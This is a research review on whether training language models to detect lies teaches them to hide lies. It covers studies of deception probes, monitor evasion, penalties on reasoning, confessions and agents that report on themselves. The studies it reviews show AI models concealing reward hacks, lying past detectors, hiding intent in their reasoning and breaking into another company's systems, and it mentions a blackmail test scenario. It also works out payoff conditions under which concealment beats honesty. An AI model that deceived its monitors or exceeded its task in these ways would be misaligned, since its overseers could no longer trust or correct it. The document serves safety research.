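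Suppose the false refund claims in the retailer's training data usually include a date but no transaction number, while the honest ones include both. The model could learn to treat a missing number as a sign of lying. If someone later told it to deceive a customer about a refund, it could invent a number, making the lie more convincing and harder for a similar detector to catch. Knowing this wouldn't help it lie about whether a product is in stock. And if it had learned that replies to angry customers are more often false, it couldn't use that to improve a lie, because the customer's mood isn't part of its reply.

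Training a model to reason about deceivers could have broader effects. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on games of Avalon, in which two "Evil" players hide among three "Good" ones. The training data include written reasoning about what each player believes and, for strong suspects, what they want others to believe and why. GPT-5.4 wrote this reasoning without knowing the players' roles.

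In 25 new games, the best trained model detected deception better than GPT-5.6 Sol and about as well as Claude Opus 5.5. In 20 games between humans, every trained version scored higher than the untrained model on F1, which combines the share of Evil players a detector finds with the share of its accusations that are right. The skill carried over from generated dialogue to human speech, though the game was the same.

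A good liar also needs to predict what a listener will believe, so this kind of training seems more likely to improve deception than training on one-letter verdicts. Saad and colleagues trained the model as a detector. To test whether it also became a better deceiver, the trained and untrained models could each play the Evil side against the same opponents.

### The missing experiment

A literature search found no study that trained a language model to detect lies and then measured how often or how well it lied. Hopkins and colleagues mention that other kinds of fine-tuning might make models more honest about their lies, but leave the question open.

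*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training for this kind of honesty. Each of its 770 examples contains a factual question, a right or wrong answer from the assistant, and a follow-up question about whether that answer was true, which the assistant always answers truthfully. The aim is for models to report their hidden objectives when asked. A model could become much better at reporting these objectives without lying any less, so the retailer would need to measure both.

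A closer experiment used the game Among Us, in which "crewmates" try to identify an imposter. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to name the imposter at several points in each discussion, with the same loss as in one-token training. Crewmates won far more often when this was combined with RL that rewarded winning than with RL alone. Adding a reward for messages that shifted other crewmates' suspicion toward the imposter helped only a little more, bringing the win rate to twice that of RL alone.

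The researchers conclude that training the model to listen had indirectly improved its speech, since it often shared its suspicions without being rewarded for it. The win rates don't establish this, because a crewmate that votes more accurately will win more often even if it speaks no better. The speech was also honest, so an improvement wouldn't show whether the model had become a better liar.

The same setup could test that, however. The imposter in these games was a copy of the model that had trained only on identifying imposters. The researchers could replace it with the untrained model, keep the same crewmates, and compare how often they voted for the wrong player. If the trained copy misled them more often, practice at detection would have improved its deception.

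KnownLieBench would suit the retailer even better, because it measures capability and propensity separately. At the lowest level of customer trust, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of cases when it had only an incentive to lie, and in 88% when the prompt told it to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53% and 86% of cases under the same two conditions. The benchmark also records whether the customer noticed the lie and whether they got what they were owed.

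Using it to fine-tune models for honesty made them lie less when they had an incentive to. Fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception didn't clearly change how often models lied under an incentive, but it made their lies more successful in control dialogues, where they had no incentive to lie. Neither method trained models to detect lies, but the results show that training can change how well a model lies without clearly changing how often it lies.

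To run the missing experiment, the retailer could test its model on this benchmark before and after detection training, along with a comparison copy trained to label products. The simulated customer would have to stay the same throughout, because lies succeeded more often with trusting customers. In the original tests, among models that lied often enough to compare, about 18% of lies told under an incentive succeeded with distrustful customers, compared with 58% with trusting ones.

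### Whether good liars are good detectors

If lying and detecting lies depended on the same skill, models that were good at one should be good at the other. *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse, 2024) compared the two abilities in GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model wrote arguments that right answers to exam questions were wrong or that wrong answers were right, and each then judged the answers after reading such arguments. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly 70% to about 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

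More capable models were slightly better at resisting these arguments, but they weren't better at misleading others. GPT-3.5 misled the least, partly because it failed to argue for the wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases, compared with about 5% for the Llama models. Excluding those cases weakened the pattern but didn't reverse it. This is some evidence that models can improve at resisting such arguments without improving at misleading others, but four models are too few to settle the question. Also, when the exam answer was wrong, the prompt stated that it had "already been proven to be correct", so a model wasn't lying if it believed the prompt.

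Game-based tests give similar results. *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark based on the game Werewolf, reviews earlier studies in which models lied convincingly but were poor at detecting lies. In one of them, *Hoodwinked*, GPT-4 was a convincing imposter, but the models were weak at spotting imposters. Newer models may have caught up on detection, since Qwen3-235B did well when Hopkins and colleagues asked it about lies. Even so, the earlier results suggest that a model can learn to lie well without much skill at recognizing lies.

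In people, skill at detecting lies and skill at telling them seem to go together. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) describes a 2012 experiment in which 51 adults sat in small groups and took turns stating true or false opinions while the others judged them. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50. Judges were right only 54% of the time on average, but the better people were at telling others' lies from truths, the harder their own lies were to tell from their truths. The correlation between skill at detecting lies and detectability as a liar was −0.35, and it didn't seem to depend on IQ or empathy.

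The same research group repeated the experiment with 75 adults and found a correlation of −0.47 (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015, *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*). Squaring the correlations shows that differences in one skill account for about 12% of the variation in the other in the first experiment and 22% in the second. Two older studies found no significant relationship, though one came close. The participants in those studies didn't interact, which might explain the difference.

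Timing is one possible link between detecting lies and telling them. In the 2015 experiment, people took an average of 5.5 seconds to start a lie and 4.1 to start a true statement, and the difference was smaller for better liars. Someone who knows that hesitation gives liars away could use this to catch others and to avoid being caught. *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* suggests that what listeners expect of a liar affects how liars behave. A chatbot's written reply contains no such pause, so this link wouldn't apply to the retailer's model, although the model might learn to avoid giveaways in its wording.

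None of this shows that training people to detect lies would make them better liars. Practice at lying could instead make people better at detecting lies. In the 2015 experiment, people who considered lying more acceptable lied more successfully, and the researchers suggest that they may have had more practice.

Both skills could also depend on a third ability, such as understanding what other people believe. Suppose that each standard deviation of this shared ability adds 0.6 standard deviations to both skills, and that the other influences on each skill are unrelated to this ability and to each other. The correlation between the skills is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, close to the first experiment's result. A course that only taught people to notice hesitation would improve their detection but not the shared ability, so they would lie no better. A course that raised the shared ability by one standard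 deviation would improve both skills by 0.6 standard deviations.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen group of people to detect lies and then test how well they lie. *Deception research today* reviews experiments in which a brief intervention changed how people lied, but the participants practiced lying, not detecting lies. In one experiment, telling participants to speed up their deceptive answers and giving them a short training session made their response times for lies and truths indistinguishable.

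Hopkins and colleagues' training seems to have been more like the course on hesitation. The models didn't become much better at recognizing new kinds of lie, as they should have if the training had improved a shared ability to understand deception.

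## When training on a detector's verdicts produces honesty and when it produces concealment

Even narrow knowledge about lies could help a model hide them if it tells the kinds of lie it has learned to recognize. The argument that recognition training leads to concealment has four premises:

1. Training a model to recognize lies teaches it what lie detectors respond to.
2. The model can use that knowledge when it writes.
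3. Something rewards the model for using it.
4. The detector that checks the model's replies responds to the same cues.

If all four hold, we should expect the model to go on lying in ways that the detector misses.

### What the argument needs besides recognition

Recognition training probably teaches a model some of the cues, though perhaps only narrow ones. Hopkins and colleagues' detectors did well on familiar kinds of lies and poorly on new ones.

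Two experiments, neither of which involved lying, give mixed evidence on whether a model can use such cues in its writing. One-token training changed the summaries that Martin and Roger's model wrote, so what a model learns from verdicts can affect its writing. However, Razin and colleagues' small model recognized valid routes almost perfectly but couldn't write any.

Whether the detector responds to the same cues as the model depends on how the detector works. If the retailer trains both on the same labeled conversations, they may well learn the same cues. But if the detector is a program that compares each reply with the order record, the model can't get a lie past it by knowing how false replies tend to sound. Evasion sometimes carries over from one trained detector to another. The text that Bakhtin and colleagues selected was harder for a second detector to catch, and *Fixed or just hidden?*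 (Hochberg, 2026) cites an experiment in which models trained against one probe also evaded some probes not used in training.

Recognition training doesn't reward a model for telling lies or hiding them, because its loss depends only on the verdict. That reward has to come from somewhere else, such as later RL in which customers rate the replies and a detector penalizes lies. Training on filtered drafts has a similar effect, since the only lies that pass the filter are ones the recognizer missed. The model could also use what it learned without any reward if someone told it to deceive and avoid detection.

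*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes a model that earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns more reward on average, even after the penalties, RL can teach the model to treat the rule as an obstacle instead of as evidence of what its developers want. Understanding the rule better doesn't remove this incentive. Baum points out that a model might explain safety rules well when asked and still fail to apply them during a task.

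### A lie detector in preference training

Cundy and Gleave's experiment shows that reward can produce concealment in a model with no recognition training. They considered a developer with cheap raters, who prefer lies they don't notice, and expensive raters, who always spot a lie. The developer can't afford to have the expensive raters check every reply, so a lie detector decides which ones they see.

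Cundy and Gleave trained their probe on 5% of the DolusChat examples and used it to label the rest. The simulated rater knew about a lie only if the probe flagged it, in which case the rater usually chose the truthful reply. Otherwise, it usually chose the lie. With the rewards given earlier (+2 for an undetected lie, +1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie), raters prefer a detected lie to the truth only 12% of the time. The paper gives this figure as 5%, but its formula gives 12%, as does the researchers' summary, *Avoiding AI Deception*.

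The probe had no other role in the training. The researchers used the raters' choices to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with either direct preference optimization (DPO) or GRPO. With DPO, the model learned from the fixed pairs of replies. With GRPO, a reward model first learned to predict the raters' choices, and the policy then generated eight replies to each prompt and learned from their scores. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' replies contradicted the facts in the prompt, and its judgments matched those of human judges 91% of the time.

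Four of the models show how far apart the outcomes were:

| Training | Share of lies the detector caught during labeling | Share of the model's replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model's 22% lying rate is surprisingly high. Many of those lies were trivial, or came in conversations where the prompt said someone was forcing the assistant to lie. Still, training with a good detector left the model more honest than it was before, and training with a poor one made it lie almost all the time.

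### What decided between honesty and evasion

The most important factor was the share of lies the detector caught. With GRPO, models lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than 80% of lies, and more than 85% of the time when it caught 60 to 70%.

A simple calculation shows that these models weren't just gambling on getting away with ordinary lies. If the detector catches a share t of lies, an ordinary lie earns on average

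−1 · t + 2 · (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, so ordinary lies get a higher average reward only if t is below one-third. When t is 57%, an ordinary lie gets about 0.29 on average, less than the truth. The model still lied 93% of the time because it had learned to tell the kind of lies the detector missed. When the researchers tested such models with the same detector and threshold they had used in labeling, the detector caught almost none of the lies.

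To stay on the safe side of this line, a developer may have to accept more false alarms. The detector caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at a rate of 1%. If the retailer had 9,900 honest replies to check, the stricter setting would flag about 99 of them instead of 10. Those extra false alarms are worth accepting if the stricter setting makes the model honest rather than deceptive, but a manager who sees only the false alarms might choose the looser one.

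Keeping the policy close to the original model also reduced lying. With the detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the KL coefficient β, which sets the penalty for drifting from the original model, from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of lies from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of replies were undetected lies, and writing quality fell as β got smaller. With the detector that caught 91%, β made much less difference. The penalty worked because the original model seldom lied. If the retailer's model already lied often, the same penalty would help preserve the lying.

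The training method mattered because GRPO lets a model explore, whereas DPO gives it one fixed pair of replies to each prompt. The DPO models seem to have learned how often raters preferred lies, but not which lies the detector missed. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, raters would prefer the lie in about 23% of pairs, and the DPO model lied in 15% of its replies. Across all the detectors tested, DPO models lied about half as often as GRPO models, and never more than 65% of the time.

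It is less obvious why an accurate detector should make GRPO models honest, since an undetected lie still earned the most reward. Cundy and Gleave propose that the reward model's training data contained too few undetected lies for it to learn what they had in common. They tested this by training a second reward model on the true reward for each reply. When the detector caught 70% of lies, this second model recognized about 55% of the undetected ones, and the policy lied about 90% of the time. When the detector caught 88%, the second model recognized only about 35% of the undetected lies, and the policy lied about 25% of the time. The researchers doubt that this difference in recognition fully explains such a large change in lying.

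This is the closest the experiment comes to recognition training, because the reward model is a recognizer. The policies generally lied more when they trained with the second reward model, which was better at telling detected lies from undetected ones. So better recognition contributed to concealment, but the recognition happened in a separate model and affected the policy only through the reward.

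The same explanation suggests that the results may not hold for stronger models. A larger reward model might need fewer examples to learn what the detector misses, so a detector that catches 90% of lies might no longer be good enough. But the probe was slightly more accurate in larger models, with an AUROC of 0.981 at 1 billion parameters and 0.995 at 70 billion. The researchers trained policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size. They used one dataset and simulated raters, so the exact thresholds probably won't carry over to the retailer's conversations.

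Some of the lies evaded the detector only at the threshold used in training. Many replies from the model trained with the 57% detector got higher lie scores than honest replies, but not high enough to cross that threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

### When hiding pays more than stopping

Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, models training mathematically as a form of selection and asks which behavior it would favor. In the model, an AI system earns a reward of 1 for completing a task. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat secretly, or report that it can't do the task. Cheating reduces the net reward by k, and concealing it reduces the net reward by a further c. A monitor detects open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with a lower probability d_K.

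Some tasks are unsolvable, meaning no honest work can earn the reward. The retailer would have such tasks if it rewarded its model for satisfying customers, because a customer whose refund hasn't gone out may be satisfied only by a false reply.

Suppose the developer responds to cheating by withholding the reward whenever the monitor detects it. The average payoffs are then

open cheating: 1 − d_O − k

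concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k

Concealed cheating pays more than open cheating if

d_O − d_K > c

so concealment wins if it lowers the chance of detection by more than it costs. Giving up on an unsolvable task earns 0. When concealment is the better way to cheat, the penalty therefore stops cheating on these tasks only if

d_K > 1 − c − k

If the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, the difference in detection is 0.6. With both costs at 0.1, that difference is well above the cost of concealment, so concealed cheating has a higher payoff than open cheating. The monitor would have to catch more than 80% of concealed cheating to stop it. The table gives the payoffs on an unsolvable task. Its last two columns show two other remedies, with a reward of 0.6 for a correct report.

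| Action | No penalty | Penalty for detected cheating | No reward for any cheating | Penalty, plus reward for honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheat openly | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Cheat and conceal it | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Report that the task can't be done | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Before the penalty, the system would cheat openly on every unsolvable task, and the monitor would flag 90 of every 100 cases. Afterwards, the system would still cheat on every one, but the monitor would flag only 30 of every 100. The developer would see flags fall by two-thirds even though the system cheated on these tasks just as often.

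The penalty does work on tasks that the system knows it can solve. If honest work takes 0.2 off the reward, it earns 0.8 on such a task. That is less than open cheating earned before the penalty (0.9) but more than concealed cheating earns after it (0.5). When the system is unsure whether it can solve a task, honest work earns, on average, 0.8 times the chance that the task is solvable. In this example, concealed cheating earns more once the system puts the chance that the task is unsolvable above 37.5%. A system that overestimates this chance would therefore also cheat on some tasks it could have done.

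A harsher penalty can help, but it also increases the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating. Suppose the developer adds a penalty for each detection, on top of withholding the reward. If the monitor never flags honest behavior, a penalty above about 1.7 times the reward makes concealed cheating worse than giving up. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest behavior, the penalty has to exceed 2.5 times the reward, because giving up is sometimes penalized too. If the monitor flags honest behavior as often as concealed cheating, no penalty is large enough to make concealed cheating the worse option.

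Concealment may also be rare when the penalty begins and take a while to spread. A developer who measures the effect early might see a real improvement that doesn't last.

Hochberg proposes using a second monitor, which the developer never uses in training, to check whether cheating has stopped or only become harder to see. If 20% of tasks involve concealed cheating and the training monitor catches 30% of it, that monitor flags 6% of tasks. A second monitor that catches 80% flags 16%. If cheating had stopped, both would flag nothing, assuming neither gives false alarms. But agreement between the monitors doesn't prove that a model is honest, because cheating that gets past the training monitor may also get past the second one.

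### How well the conditions fit real training

Hochberg found the conditions broadly consistent with nine published experiments. This is a weak test, because none of the experiments measured the costs or both detection rates. Conclusions that are exact in the mathematical model may not apply to language models, which use shared weights for different tasks.

The experiments suggest that concealment isn't inevitable. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (*CoT Monitoring*, 2025) trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalized it when a second model found signs of cheating in its written thoughts. The model was more capable and better behaved after limited training, but after prolonged training it still cheated and no longer revealed its intent. In a study by Anthropic, penalizing cheating on coding tasks prevented both the cheating and the broader misalignment that it otherwise caused.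 That cheating was easy to detect, and we would expect a penalty to work best in such cases.

*Steering RL Training* compares ways to reduce reward hacking, including penalizing samples that a monitor flags and screening, which leaves flagged samples out of the training update. With a perfect monitor, the interventions prevented cheating and matched or beat the performance of a model trained where cheating wasn't possible. They still reduced cheating when the monitor was less accurate.

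Hochberg also reanalyzed 266 training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study that rewarded models for passing a visible coding test and penalized them when a deception probe gave a high score. The finished model's programs passed the visible test over 30 percentage points more often than the full set of tests in 72% of runs with no penalty, 53% with the weakest penalty, 34% with the middle one and 14% with the strongest. Stronger penalties were therefore associated with better behavior as well as lower probe scores.

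The probe scores alone would still have misled a developer. Of the 119 runs where the finished model scored low, 75 had a gap of more than 10 points. Applying the same probe to the original model's activations while it read the finished model's programs caught some of these cases, but 33 of the 67 runs that passed both checks still had such a gap. A low deception score therefore doesn't guarantee good work, though a large gap doesn't prove that a model meant to cheat, since a program can fail the extra tests for innocent reasons.

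### Where recognition training could change the outcome

Hochberg's model doesn't include recognition training, but such training could change two of its terms. If an AI model learns what gives cheating away and can use that knowledge when it writes, concealment might become easier (a lower c) or harder to detect (a lower d_K). If the training is instead applied to a separate monitor, the monitor might catch more concealed cheating (a higher d_K). These are inferences from the model's conditions, and no experiment has measured either effect.

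In the example above, making concealment easier changes little, because the system would conceal its cheating anyway. Cutting the deduction for the difficulty of concealment from 0.1 to 0 raises the payoff of concealed cheating from 0.5 to 0.6. The effect could be decisive if concealment were difficult at first. With a deduction of 0.7, concealed cheating would have a payoff of −0.1, which is worse than giving up. If recognition training cut the deduction to 0.4, the payoff would be 0.2, which is better than giving up.

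A better monitor may also fail to deter concealed cheating until its detection rate is high enough. Raising that rate from 30% to 70% lowers the payoff of cheating from 0.5 to 0.1, which is still better than giving up. At 85%, the payoff is −0.05, and cheating is no longer worthwhile.

Neither change would matter if cheating earned no reward. Even if the retailer's model learned how to hide a lie, RL would not favor hidden lies unless they earned more than honest replies. The retailer could reduce the risk further by keeping the lie detector and the customer-service model as separate copies, so that training one doesn't change the other's weights. What the detector has learned could then affect the replies only through the reward, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

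### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how Google mistakenly trained against a model's reasoning when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts applied to what the model wrote while thinking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures.

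During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks also became 26% more common, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacks. The comparison covers only what the model mentioned, so it doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the increase in hacking.

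The result fits Hochberg's conditions well. A model probably loses little by leaving something out of its reasoning, at least on tasks that don't require much written thought, and a shortcut it doesn't mention can still earn the full reward. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalize what a model writes while thinking.

Developers may find this rule hard to follow. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and this was at least the second such incident. If the retailer relies on its model's reasoning to catch lies, it should check that no part of the reward depends on that reasoning.

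### Removing the reward for cheating

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the bad behavior, whether or not anyone detects it. In the example, open cheating would then receive a reward of −0.1 and concealed cheating −0.2, so concealment would have no advantage at any level of detection. A developer of coding models could prevent them from editing the tests and score their programs on tests they never see. The retailer could check each reply against the order record when scoring it, so that a false claim about a refund receives no reward even if it pleases the customer.

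This works only for flaws the developer knows about. Hochberg warns that if developers repair only the flaws their monitors reveal, cheating that the monitors can't see will still be rewarded. For example, the retailer's order record wouldn't expose a false claim about whether a product suits the customer. Cheating may also decline slowly if a failed attempt loses the model little reward.

Developers can also keep the monitor's verdicts out of the training reward. Hochberg reports that OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a sample, because penalizing those samples might teach models to hide misbehavior. The monitor then remains a useful measure of what training is doing. But training also continues to reward the misbehavior, so developers still have to use the monitor's warnings to find and fix the source of that reward.

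### Rewarding honest reports

A model that can't complete a task may cheat because it gets no reward for being honest. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a set of 898 security tasks broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their shared message board. After the break-in, OpenAI said it would reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

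In the worked example above, the reward of 0.6 for a correct report that a task is impossible is more than the 0.5 that concealed cheating earns. But the system could also collect that reward by calling solvable tasks impossible, so the developer has to check some of the reports. With the numbers used above, checking about 27% of them would remove the incentive to conceal without encouraging the system to report tasks where honest work would earn more. If the developer checked more, the system would go back to concealed cheating on some tasks where it was unsure. If the developer checked fewer, the system would report some tasks it should have tried. The right share depends on how often the monitor misses concealed cheating, which the developer doesn't know.

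The timing of the reward for reports might matter too. Hochberg simulated a small network with weights shared across tasks. When the penalty and the reward for reports began together, reports failed to replace concealed cheating in about half of the runs with one training algorithm and in all runs with another. Rewarding reports from the start of training solved this in nearly all runs.

OpenAI has tested a different arrangement. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write a second output after its answer, reporting whether it followed its instructions. The reward for this confession depends only on its honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward it received for the original answer. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, admitting to a violation raises the model's reward, and nothing in a confession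 counts against the model.

A model might still try to fool the judge that scores its confessions, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should usually be easier. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a hack has a 50% chance, so hacking is the better strategy. When the model then has to confess, denying the hack might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model can point to exactly what it did wrong, so an honest confession may convince the judge more often, which would make honesty the better strategy.

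One experiment tested this with a weak judge that scored both the model's answers and its confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. As training went on, the model learned to mislead the judge about its answers, and the judge caught fewer failures. Over the same period, the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. The model became more deceptive in its answers but more honest in its confessions because the two rewards favored different things.

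Confessions are less reliable outside such tests. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that when a version of GPT-5 trained this way misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations, so many cases may have gone unconfessed. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to miss a failure when they were confused than when they had misbehaved deliberately. A model may also report honestly on the problems it is asked about but never mention the ones nobody thought to ask about.

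Confessions aren't designed to reduce the behavior they report. In the retailer's case, the model would still be rewarded for a lie that pleased the customer, and it would earn a further reward for telling the retailer about it. The retailer could correct the reply, but RL wouldn't train the model to tell such lies less often.

A later method builds the report into the action. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, gave agents a tool for reporting their own scheming. They instructed the agents to pursue a hidden side task, inserted a call to the tool next to each action that served it, and fine-tuned the agents on about 400 pairs of examples. The examples came from 45 simulated environments. The researchers then measured how often an agent completed a hidden task without anyone detecting it in 15 new environments:

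| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

The improvement came from detection: when told to carry out a hidden task, GPT-4.1 still succeeded about as often as before the training, but it reported itself. It almost never reported harmless work. The training also carried over to a test in which nobody told the agent to misbehave, but it had an opportunity to blackmail or otherwise stop an executive who wanted to replace it.

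This training resembles recognition training because the agents have to recognize their own covert misbehavior to report it. It made misbehavior easier to detect, whereas the argument for evasion implies that it would become harder. The difference is that the agents learned by imitating examples of self-reporting, and nothing in the training rewarded them for keeping quiet.

When Lee and colleagues repeatedly revised the agents' instructions to defeat each defense, neither self-reporting nor an outside monitor was fully reliable, and using both together worked best. They did not test whether agents keep reporting under RL that penalizes it. If the retailer reduced its model's reward for each lie the model reported, staying quiet would earn more reward than reporting, and the model could learn to stop reporting its lies without telling fewer of them.
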